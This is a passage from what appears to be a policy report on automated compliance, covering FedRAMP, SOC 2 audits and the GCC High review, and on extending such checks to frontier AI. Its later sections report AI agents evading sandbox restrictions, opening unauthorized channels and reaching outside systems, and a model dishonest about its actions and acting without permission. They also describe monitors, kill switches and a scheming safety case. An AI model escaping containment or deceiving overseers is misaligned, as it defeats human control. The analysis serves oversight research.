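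Rewriting the standard should work better than relying on each organization to notice the gap. After the researchers reported the network problem, the card council's working group replied that version 4, then in draft, already extended the rules to the whole network. The researchers also tried to contact the IRS nine times over three months but got only automatic replies.

They also asked the organizations that catalog software vulnerabilities to record the flaws in the tax standard, but those organizations refused because a standard isn't software. A programmer who finds a flaw in a payroll program can report it to a public database that warns its users. There was no such database for flaws in a rule, even though thousands of organizations might be following it.

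FedRAMP's new rules leave some room for the same problem in 20x. Providers "should" apply all the indicators to everything in the assessment's scope, but they don't have to. A provider could measure its web servers thoroughly and its payroll database hardly at all, unless an assessor noticed and objected.

### Text written to fill a form

In 1990, federal reviewers already suspected that agencies had written security plans only to satisfy a submission requirement. Such a plan at least took a manager a few days to write, whereas a language model can write one in minutes, with a convincing paragraph for every control.

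This is a good reason for FedRAMP not to count generative AI output as deterministic telemetry, a restriction it kept in its final rules. If asked how the payroll service disables idle accounts, a language model can write a plausible answer from the wording of the control alone. That answer could be the same whether or not the contractor's forgotten account is still open.

The restriction governs only what a provider may call telemetry and doesn't ban AI-written text from the rest of the package. A provider could presumably have a language model write a script that exports a list of accounts, because the list itself would still come from the database. In early 2026, FedRAMP proposed ranking providers higher in its Marketplace, the public list of cloud services, if they replaced written descriptions with telemetry.

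The allegations against Delve, a start-up that sells automated compliance, illustrate how generated text could corrupt an audit. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on a company's security controls. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claimed to be a former customer, accused Delve of structural fraud, as summarized in Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026). According to DeepDelver, Delve gave customers fabricated evidence, including minutes of board meetings and results of tests that never took place. Customers allegedly had to either adopt this evidence or do most of the work by hand. DeepDelver also claimed that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and that the audit firms simply approved them.

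The most specific allegation, about a leaked spreadsheet of draft reports, is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used nearly identical text apart from the customer's name, logo and signature (Blasting News, *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'*, 2026). That wouldn't prove fraud by itself, because audit reports contain a lot of standard wording and companies that use the same tool may have similar controls. It would be much harder to explain identical test results for different companies' systems, or minutes of a board meeting that never took place.

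Delve denied the accusations and called them misleading. It said it provides an automation platform and doesn't issue compliance reports. Independent licensed auditors write the final reports and opinions, it said, and customers can choose their own auditor. Delve also said that what DeepDelver called fabricated evidence was templates to help teams document their processes. The company then disabled the button for booking a demonstration on its website, and its investor Insight Partners removed an article praising it. These steps don't prove the allegations, and neither Blasting News article reports a finding by a court or regulator.

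If the accusations were true, automation would have made the fraud easier without making the audits any better. A template and a false record can look exactly alike once a customer has put its name on them. To tell them apart, somebody has to ask the customer's staff about the meeting or repeat the test.

This matters to federal agencies because FedRAMP accepts a recent SOC 2 report as a basis for Class A certification, its lowest level. The provider must supply the complete report and verified documents about the auditor's engagement. It must also explain in its own words how it meets FedRAMP's additional rules, since FedRAMP warns that "see SOC 2 report" isn't much help. These requirements could expose a report with no audit behind it, but they are less useful if the company hired an auditor who tested nothing. A separate assessment by a FedRAMP-recognized firm is optional in Class A.

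### Reviewers with a reason to approve

A cloud provider chooses and pays the firm that assesses it for FedRAMP, so an assessor who reports too many problems may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Some of these firms also advise other providers on how to pass. FedRAMP stopped using the term "third-party assessment organization" partly because the two roles caused confusion. It also stopped assessors from submitting applications for their clients, because this made it unclear who was responsible for the contents.

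Some auditors don't depend on the organization they inspect for their next contract. The IRS's own staff coordinate inspections under the tax standard, and regional electricity bodies employ the auditors who inspect power companies.

In 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. The investigation used internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, several of them anonymous. The case shows how a service can win approval after reviewers have found the evidence inadequate. It isn't a failure of automated checks, because the review relied on documents and meetings.

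The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and began using it, after a paid assessor and the department's own staff had evaluated the service. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft said this was too difficult for the whole product, so the reviewers suggested starting with its email service, Exchange Online. After several months, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that didn't show where it encrypted and decrypted the data. The reviewers supplied a template but never got the detail they wanted, even for email.

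Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation and had found other ways to share the information. John Bergin, its main contact with the government, said FedRAMP had no standard for such diagrams, so something was always missing. The lack of a standard may explain some of the early confusion, but it is a less convincing explanation for the period after FedRAMP sent a template. Former reviewers also said Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same kind of detail.

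According to a former reviewer, the two assessment firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get enough information for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share confidentially any concerns they were unwilling to put in their official reports. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions. Kratos stood by its recommendation and said it would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet. Microsoft said it knew of no such private discussions.

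FedRAMP may have learned through the private channel about problems it would otherwise have missed. But agencies relying on the official report couldn't see those warnings, and Microsoft couldn't answer them. The General Services Administration (GSA) said assessors should put such problems in a formal finding, and that the payment system creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards. But if the system needed a confidential channel for bad news, it evidently put some pressure on auditors, even if most resisted it.

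FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft it would have to start again. The Justice Department objected. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, supported Microsoft and criticized FedRAMP's work, according to two people who attended. She had approved GCC High, and her department already depended on it. Microsoft hired her in 2025. The company said her hiring was unrelated to the decisions about GCC High and that she stands by her department's evaluation.

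A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which examined only two of the product's many services. The team found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and repaired them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft said it never received this feedback. FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, subject to conditions, and warned agencies in an attached report about the deficiencies and unknown risks. The reviewers noted in their summary that a refusal would affect several agencies already using the product.

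The assessors' fees are only part of the explanation. FedRAMP received no money from Microsoft, but it had let agencies use the service for almost five years during the review, and by then a refusal would have disrupted their work. A government-paid assessor would have faced the same difficulty. Completing the review before agencies depended on the service would have helped more, but it would also have delayed some agencies' move from older data centers that may have been less secure.

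The warning report also omitted information that agencies needed. In 2025 the Justice Department learned from an earlier ProPublica story that Microsoft was using engineers in China to maintain systems including GCC High, although the department generally barred foreigners from such work. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan for GCC High hadn't mentioned the engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice. A program that checked whether the security plan was complete and valid would not have flagged the omission.

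GSA now says FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves, not to determine whether a service is secure enough. That could work for an agency with a large security staff. Other agencies rely on FedRAMP because they can't do a thorough review, and FedRAMP itself is short of staff. Some former employees told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA disputes this, citing reforms and stronger oversight.

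### How often anyone has used the sanctions

FedRAMP can warn the public or other agencies about a provider, impose a corrective action plan, or revoke a certification. Under its early 2026 proposal on machine-readable packages, a provider that didn't update its package after a significant change would have received a public notice and three months to comply. After a second failure within a year, it would have lost its certification and had to wait three months to submit a new package. FedRAMP scaled back the proposal before these penalties took effect. The penalties under its new vulnerability rules don't begin until December 2026.

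The clearest documented corrective action plan in the GCC High case applied to an assessor, Kratos. FedRAMP imposed the plan because it thought the firm should have pressed Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training. It could eventually have lost its accreditation under the plan, though ProPublica doesn't report that it did. Neither ProPublica's investigation nor FedRAMP's 2026 rules gives a total for corrective action plans or revocations, so it is hard to judge how seriously providers take the threat.

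The threat of revocation is least credible for the most widely used services. FedRAMP warns that canceling a certification has severe consequences for a provider's agency customers, and it asks providers who cancel voluntarily to give 120 days' notice. FedRAMP can revoke a payroll service's certification and help the customer move if only one small agency uses it, but if 40 agencies do, all 40 will have a reason to oppose revocation, much as commanders waiting for software would oppose revoking a cATO. The IRS can also cut off an agency's access to data under the tax standard, but the agency can apply for a six-month waiver, and Stevens and colleagues found nothing in the text to prevent endless renewals.

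Heavy fines have a different drawback. Electricity companies can face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and the industry's regulator fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 violations between 2015 and 2018. The grid expert said that companies are also fined for problems they report themselves, which discourages them from looking. Some were reluctant to install a separate server for security logs because they could be fined over one more device. He suggested ending fines for self-reported problems. That seems sensible if companies also have to fix the problems promptly, since otherwise they could report a problem and leave it open.

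The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from people who knowingly make false claims for payment. In 2021 the Justice Department announced that it would use the act against contractors who misrepresented their cybersecurity. ProPublica does not report how many settlements followed.

ProPublica reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about the security of the company's cloud platform. Prosecutors also accuse her of hiding deficiencies from the company's assessors and telling others to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors haven't charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself. ProPublica found no public sign of a similar case against Microsoft or anyone else involved in approving GCC High.

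Fraud cases can deter people from inventing evidence, but much box-checking involves no false statement. A company may truthfully report that every server has antivirus software or that its card network passed inspection. FedRAMP warned agencies that GCC High carried unknown risks. Prosecutors can't do much about a true statement that gives too little assurance, so agencies and standard-setters have to ask for better evidence.

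## Trials of machine-checked compliance on AI systems

Federal security programs check the computers, accounts and procedures around a piece of software. If the payroll agency buys an AI system to rank job applicants, those checks can establish who can log in to it, but not whether it ranks people fairly. In 2026 researchers began adapting the federal methods to questions like the second. They have built working tools, but have tested them on fairly easy cases.

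### Sixteen additions to OSCAL

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) extended OSCAL, NIST's format for security plans and assessments, to cover AI rules, mainly the EU AI Act. Articles 9 to 15 of the act require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for credit scoring, to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs and demonstrate accuracy. (The EU has since postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.) The act doesn't give providers a machine-readable format for documenting this work. A bank may also follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and would then have to document one bias check three times.

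An OSCAL entry for a control can carry a list of properties. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16:

| What the properties record | Names |
|---|---|
| The measurement and the pass mark | metric_key, operator, threshold |
| What to examine, when and how | target_type, lifecycle_phase, evaluation_window, evaluation_method |
| How serious a failure is, and whether the software logs it, warns somebody or blocks the process | severity, enforcement_mode |
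| The risk, remedy, policy and objective behind the check | risk_id, treatment_id, policy_id, objective_id |
| Why the pass mark is defensible | threshold_justification, risk_acceptance_criteria, stakeholder_consultation_ref |

Other OSCAL software ignores properties it doesn't recognize. This keeps the files compatible with existing tools, but a tool built for federal security plans would skip the pass mark and show only the description.

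The researchers chose OSCAL partly because they share the mistaken belief that FedRAMP requires it. Their better argument is that one OSCAL file can link a single bias check to all three sets of rules.

### From a credit policy to an open repair item

Their main test used the German Credit dataset, a standard teaching set of 1,000 loan records with 20 features each. It has 700 good credit risks and 300 bad ones. The model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

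A compliance officer writes a policy file with five controls, and the developer then adds a few lines around the training script. The tool's seven probes automatically record details such as the functions the script calls, the software libraries it uses, and a hash of the data, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Meanwhile, its rule engine looks up each measurement in a catalogue of 104, calculates it and compares it with the pass mark.

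| Stage | Check | Result | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Size of smaller class relative to larger | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Gender disparity ratio | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Age disparity ratio | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | Minimum 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Gender gap in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

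The disparity ratio is the lowest rate of an outcome in any group divided by the highest. When the age check failed, the engine recorded 0.286 as an observation and marked the finding "not satisfied". It also created a risk entry with the measurement, the value and the pass mark, then opened a linked repair item in the plan of action and milestones. An auditor can therefore trace the repair item back to the number that caused it. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues don't mention an owner or due date for the item, and someone at the bank would have to supply both.

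This part of the test worked, but the numbers in the files are less reliable than the files themselves. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report "positive" rates of 35.16 percent for women and 27.68 percent for men, which give a gender ratio of 0.787. That ratio would have failed. The researchers don't explain why the table has 0.818 instead, though one of the figures may come from only part of the data.

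The researchers also seem to have compared the wrong rates. Bad risks make up 30 percent of the records, so rates of 28 and 35 percent must be the shares of men and women with bad credit. The Four-Fifths Rule, the US employment guideline that the researchers cite for the 0.80 limit, compares how often each group gets the favorable outcome, which here is good credit. In the dataset, 64.84 percent of women and 72.32 percent of men have good credit, a ratio of 0.897. The dataset therefore yields a gender ratio of 0.787, 0.818 or 0.897, and NIST's schema would accept a file containing any of them.

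The failed age check may have the same fault. Suppose 14 percent of one age group and 49 percent of another are bad risks. The ratio is 0.286, as in the test. But the shares of good risks are 86 and 51 percent, and their ratio is 0.593, which passes the age limit of 0.50. The paper doesn't give the real rates by age, so readers can't tell whether the check should have passed. It also doesn't explain why the limit is 0.50 for age but 0.80 for gender, although three of the new properties are meant for that kind of explanation.

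If the policy had set the age check to block, training would have stopped. Instead it went ahead, and the researchers tried to reduce the gender gap. They gave each record the weight

w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

where g is the person's gender and y is their credit class. Combinations that are more common than they would be if gender and credit were unrelated get a weight below 1. With the rates above, a woman with bad credit counts as 0.30/0.3516, or about 0.85 of a record, and a man with bad credit as about 1.08. In the weighted data, both genders have the same share of bad risks.

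Afterwards the gap in the model's decisions was 0.012, but the researchers don't report the gap without reweighting, so it isn't clear how much reweighting helped. The accuracy check was also very easy to pass. A program that approved everybody would be right about 70 percent of the time on this dataset, with no gender gap. No control tested the finished model for age disparity. The researchers leave that problem to a later cycle, before the bank puts the system on the market, so the test ends with the repair item still open.

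### The medical scans

The other test used a neural network that outlines 105 anatomical structures in whole-body CT scans. The researchers downloaded it already trained, as a hospital might, and ran the same tool around it with a different policy file but no changes to the code.

The main measurement was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, divided by their combined size. If each outline covers 100 points and they share 80, the coefficient is 160/200, or 0.8. The policy also covered sensitivity and specificity, with every measurement split by patients' age and gender. The run produced 37 evaluation rows, a list of 47 software dependencies and a record of the hardware.

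However, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues don't report any Dice scores or how many of the 37 rows passed. The test shows that the tool can run with a very different kind of model, but not whether that model was safe for patients.

Both systems are small and conventional compared with today's large language models, which the researchers leave to future work. The researchers exclude the most powerful general-purpose models because the EU regulates those separately. The tool also doesn't cover monitoring after release. The researchers argue that producing evidence during training is cheaper than reconstructing it for an audit. This is plausible, but they didn't measure either cost. The lead author has a declared interest in the tool's adoption because he founded Venturalítica, the company that makes it. The code is open source, so other people could rerun the credit test and settle the question about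 the ratios.

### The Trustworthy AI Posture framework

Whoever ran the CT model had a copy of it and could record a hash to show which version they tested. A company that rents a language model over the internet can't do this because it has no copy. The supplier can also replace the model without changing its name, so evidence collected last month may describe a different model from the one now in use.

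In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) of Swinburne University in Melbourne borrow the term "posture" from cybersecurity, where it means a continuously updated picture of how well an organization's controls are working. Their framework splits a broad claim about responsible use into narrower claims until each one has a test. Software reduces the test results to success or failure and combines them into a verdict on the system, and then on the whole organization. To demonstrate the framework, they mapped the Australian government's AI guardrails to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work.

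They also compared 13 existing frameworks for auditing AI and found that these relied on documents and lacked the automation needed for continuous monitoring. They then scored their own framework on the same benchmark and gave it Level 4, or "posture-ready". The score isn't surprising, since they designed both the benchmark and the framework. It measures whether a framework is organized for continuous assurance, not whether any AI system became more trustworthy.

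Lupo and colleagues treat cybersecurity as having already made this transition successfully. The State Department's experience with iPost was more mixed, because a computer's score could improve when the scanner lost contact with it. A posture score for AI would need protection against the same error, and Lupo's group provides some in its next study.

### An AI auditor at the release gate

*Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turns the framework into working software and applies it to RepoAudit, an AI agent that searches a company's code for bugs. A release gate can use RepoAudit's findings to block a code change or let it through. The software checks whether RepoAudit is still fit to influence that decision.

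The software keeps records of RepoAudit's earlier runs and sorts them into five kinds of evidence: findings, operations, egress (data leaving the system), stability and integrity. It accepts only records that are complete, recent, unaltered and from the current setup, which includes the model, the prompt and the code being searched. It then averages the accepted results for each test and combines the averages using weights from the company's policy.

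An average can hide a serious failure, so the policy can make a test mandatory. If four tests score 1, egress scores 0, and all five have equal weight, the average is 0.8. With a pass mark of 0.75, the verdict is "pass with exceptions" when egress is optional and "fail" when it is mandatory. In an improvement on iPost, the verdict is "inconclusive" if required evidence is missing or out of date, and the policy determines whether the gate holds the change or lets it through with a recorded exception.

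Three kinds of event trigger a new verdict:

- If the company changes its policy, the software judges the existing evidence by the new rules.
- If RepoAudit completes another run, the software adds the new record and recalculates.
- If the model, prompt or another part of the setup changes, the software rejects the old evidence and returns "inconclusive" until it has records from the new setup.

For evidence, the researchers ran RepoAudit 40 times with each of two OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, on a toy benchmark containing one type of Python bug. In their tests, the software correctly changed its verdict from "pass with exceptions" to "fail" under a stricter policy, and to "inconclusive" when they switched models.

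The researchers had set a limit of five seconds for a new verdict. After a policy change, the slowest of three updates took 1.1 milliseconds. They then made 1,000 copies of the assurance task from one bundle of evidence and updated them all on a single processor thread. The slowest of 30 attempts took 1.62 seconds. With eight threads, the slowest took 0.317 seconds.

These times are comfortably under the limit, but they cover only the arithmetic, not the time RepoAudit needs to run again. If a policy required 40 fresh runs after a change of model and each took three minutes, the gate would have no usable verdict for two hours, unless the company could do the runs in parallel. During that time the company would have to stop releasing software or rely on exceptions, and under commercial pressure it would probably choose the exceptions.

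Lupo and colleagues also didn't test how accurately RepoAudit finds bugs. They acknowledge this, and that they made no comparison with manual review or a competing tool. If the tests that feed the software don't measure missed bugs, the software can give an up-to-date verdict on an auditor that misses half the bugs.

They worry most about the changes that are hardest to detect. They note that a supplier may replace a model without changing its name, but their software reacts only to changes it can observe. If the supplier keeps reporting the old name, the setup looks the same and the old evidence still counts. Regular runs might reveal the swap, but only if the results changed enough to notice.

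### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is adapting its existing security controls to AI instead of writing measurements of model behavior. It is doing this with overlays, which are sets of changes to a control baseline for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five planned uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The project's name referred to "AI systems" until 20 October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government.

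NIST has not finished any of the overlays. It hoped to publish a first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline for predictive AI and moved the target for a full draft to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. The outline was still the newest document on the project page in October 2026. NIST plans to complete the series in 2027 if it has the resources, with the volume on agents last.

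The overlays therefore aren't available in OSCAL either. NIST promises to release the final versions in "different data formats" but doesn't specify which. In December 2025 Iorga and Nguyen listed the publications that NIST issues in OSCAL, including SP 800-53, and the list included no AI overlays. Converting an overlay should be fairly easy, since OSCAL's profile model is designed to record such selections and changes.

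One of the two examples in the outline of the overlays is a system that reads résumés and predicts which candidates will succeed. The sample controls include giving people, services and models only the access they need, scanning for vulnerabilities, and preventing data exfiltration. NIST says the project aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. An employer could implement all these controls and still have a system that unfairly rejects older applicants. The overlays are also voluntary, and organizations can choose which suggestions to adopt.

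### FedRAMP's priority for AI services

FedRAMP has moved faster, but it certifies cloud services and not models. In August 2025 FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to AI chat services intended for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service must:

- offer business features such as single sign-on and role-based access;
- keep customers' data separate, and not let what a model learns from that data leave the customer's environment without permission;
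- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers;
- be available through the government's main purchasing schedule;
- be able to meet the requirements for 20x within two months.

A provider that qualifies for priority gets extra help from FedRAMP and had no deadline for submitting its package to the first 20x pilot. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service to get priority.

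By early November 2026, ChatGPT had a pilot certification in Class C (moderate) and Google's Gemini for Government had one in Class B (low). Perplexity, an AI search company, had earned the first Class C certification under the final 20x rules, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*. Nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, were going through the process.

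These certifications are useful because an employee who pastes a draft contract into a chatbot needs to know that the provider protects the text and keeps it from other customers. But none of the five criteria concerns what the model writes or does. An earlier draft, FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework*, allowed for extra information such as performance metrics and responsible use policies, but left the broader evaluation to agencies.

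In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to the government through ChatGPT Enterprise. One of these models had helped carry out an autonomous digital attack only weeks earlier, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). The attack made the gap obvious without contradicting the FedRAMP certification, which had never covered how the model would behave.

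FedRAMP's rules on adaptive changes make this more important because they let a provider add a model to an approved AI service and tell its customers afterwards. An agency may therefore have access to a much more capable model through the same login before anyone there has tested it.

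## Which features suit frontier AI assurance

Some of the federal methods could still help with frontier AI. Asking three questions about each claim a developer makes helps identify which ones. Can somebody observe the claimed property directly? Does anyone other than the developer control the evidence? Does a failed check change what the developer may do?

Multifactor authentication on a payroll system does well on all three questions. Software can list the accounts that lack it, an outside assessor can run the same query, and a provider that doesn't fix the problem can eventually lose its certification. A claim that executives support security fails the first question because software can't check it. AI developers make both kinds of claims, often in the same document.

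### Safeguards around the model

The federal methods best suit the ordinary computers around a model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Access to the weight files depends on accounts and permissions, so the check for idle accounts in the payroll example would work almost unchanged. Software can compare the tools connected to a model with an approved list. An engineer can test the logs by making a harmless call and confirming that it appears. A script can test network isolation by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the model runs.

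OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several such safeguards. The company trains frontier models in restricted sandboxes on virtual machines, with network barriers that keep the whole cluster off the internet. All of this is observable, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

Guidelines that OpenAI published in September recommend keeping records of agents' activity in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This should stop anybody, including OpenAI's own staff, from quietly editing a record. Write-once storage doesn't help with activity that nobody recorded, but an outside evaluator could find such gaps by triggering harmless events and checking whether they appear in the logs.

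### What a configuration check could have caught

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how far such checks would go. In July, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that they exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, set up unauthorized communication channels and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through misconfigured DNS, the service that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

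The September fault is the kind an automatic check can find. A script inside the sandbox could have tried to reach the internet by each available route every few minutes and raised an alarm if any attempt succeeded. Reading the firewall's settings might not have been enough to find the fault, and the script would have tested DNS only if someone had thought to include it.

The July case is harder. A check could have listed every shared service that the sandboxes could reach and flagged the ones they didn't need. It could also have looked for supposedly isolated agents that could write to the same place. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges (access that stays on when nobody needs it). So there was probably something for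 such a check to find.

A configuration check can't find an unknown flaw in an approved service. To find one, somebody has to attack the system. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they shouldn't be able to contact. This is a good test, though a stronger model may later find a route these missed.

A perfect isolation score also wouldn't have shown what the agents would try to do if they got out, because it measures the sandbox and gives very little information about the model inside.

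### A new tool, more training and a weaker monitor

The next example is invented. A developer offers federal agencies a payroll assistant built on a frontier model. It may read pay records and answer employees' questions, but nothing else. The safety case relies on five pieces of evidence:

- In capability tests, the model couldn't carry out a serious cyberattack by itself.
- In 300 trial runs, it never went beyond the user's request.
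- Scripts confirmed that it couldn't reach outside systems.
- A monitor caught 95 of 100 violations that testers planted.
- Permission records show who can read the weights.

In March, the developer gives the assistant a tool for changing employees' bank details. In April, the developer trains the model further so that it finishes long tasks more often. In May, the developer switches to a cheaper monitor, which catches 60 of 100 planted violations.

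| Change | What kind of change it is | Evidence that expires | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tool | The same model can affect more | Capability tests and trial runs without the tool, the isolation test, the monitor's score on bank changes | Permissions on the weights |
| Further training | For testing purposes, a new model | All capability tests and trial runs, the monitor's score, any attack tests that used the old model | Isolation settings, and permissions if they cover the new weight file |
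| Cheaper monitor | The same model with a weaker safeguard | The old monitor's score and every conclusion that relied on it | Capability tests and trial runs from after the April training, isolation, permissions |

Under FedRAMP's rules, the bank tool and the cheaper monitor might both count as adaptive changes, so the agencies would hear about them only afterwards. The switch to a cheaper monitor is also the easiest change to miss, because it doesn't change the hash of the weight file, as further training does, or the list of tools, as the bank tool does. The developer therefore has to record the monitor's version as part of the approved configuration.

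Suppose employees use the assistant in 100,000 sessions a month and it oversteps their request in one of every 10,000, or ten times a month. The original monitor catches 95 percent of these attempts, so one gets through every two months. If the April training doubles the number of attempts, one gets through each month. With the cheaper monitor, eight do, which is 16 times as many as when the agencies approved the system.

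Most people would notice an eightfold jump, but smaller steps are easier to miss, especially if the developer compares each version only with the one before it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes comparison with the previous version among its methods for keeping a safety case current. If the comparison allows each version to be up to 10 percent riskier than the last, ten updates can make the system 2.6 times as risky without any of them failing. The developer should therefore also compare each version with the one that somebody approved.

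With that correction, reassessment after a change suits frontier AI well. The change is usually observable, even when the property the developer must retest isn't. The weakness is that outsiders have little control over the process, because the developer decides what counts as a change and may be the only one who knows it happened.

### Approving a developer's process

An official could try the Defense Department's cATO approach on an AI developer, by approving the way it trains and releases models.

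Parts of that process are fairly easy to examine. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. An outsider could confirm that each review took place before the model moved on, watch a practice shutdown, or ask who was on call on a given day.

A good process is weaker evidence about a frontier developer's next model than about a payroll software factory's next correction. The correction will probably resemble earlier ones, whereas the developer is trying to build a model that can do what its last one couldn't. For example, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It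 was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI canceled the release.

The same company had released the better model less than a month earlier, so its process didn't guarantee a well-behaved model, but its tests did catch the problem. This is a fair argument for approving a developer's sandboxing, logging and incident response in general, while still testing every model before release.

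### Public lists of open problems

An AI developer could publish something like a federal plan of action and milestones. OpenAI's September guidelines include part of this. They call for the company to publish its findings and planned improvements after it finishes investigating a serious misalignment incident, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The public would then learn about that problem, but might not learn which other known problems were still open.

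Publishing a full list of problems could help attackers, the same worry that kept federal security plans short in the 1980s. The developer could give evaluators the details and publish only the type of problem, the date it was found, the deadline and whether the repair is late. An entry might read "isolation fault, found 3 March, due 10 March, repaired 9 March". An evaluator could then repeat the isolation test to confirm the repair.

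Deadlines work less well for behavior, because nobody can honestly promise to stop a model from deceiving users by 30 April. For behavioral problems, the list should also give the interim restriction, such as keeping the bank tool switched off. Otherwise the developer can keep postponing the date while the model stays in full use.

### Withdrawing permission

OpenAI already has a fast way to revoke an internal research job's permission to use models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the company's Control Room system gives each research job an identifier. Every job that uses models as agents must also be linked to an approved safety case. When a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If someone withdraws permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds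 that output also stops if the Control Room system goes down.

This is much faster than anything in the federal programs, but the 35 seconds start only after somebody decides to stop the job. In August, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, and the activity looked like a violation of a critical security boundary, they were expected to pause it. If those targets still apply, the whole sequence could take an hour, which is long enough for an agent to do a great deal. CIOL also notes that OpenAI hasn't released independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped a job.

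In Control Room, a failed check has a real consequence, but no outsider controls it. OpenAI decides what counts as failure and can restore the permission itself.

Customers would object to revoking a deployed model's authorization, as they do with widely used cloud services. But AI developers have an advantage in that they can restore the previous version of a model exactly, and most of the old evidence still applies if they restore the tools and monitors too. In the payroll example, the agencies could lose the bank tool and the April training but keep an assistant that answers questions. A developer that has published its weights can't do this because it can't recall the copies.

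### Why claims about behavior fit badly

SP 800-53 specifies what disabling an idle account involves, but AI has no settled catalog of that kind for properties like stealth or honesty.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and some awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one.

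The argument didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to use their own definition: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It also didn't specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and other additions. If the payroll assistant had a safety case like this, nobody could tell whether the bank tool invalidated the safety case.

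The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad code deployment. The Knight loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The outage shows that a privileged but careless system can do severe damage openly, so a model with similar access could be dangerous even if it scored very low on stealth.

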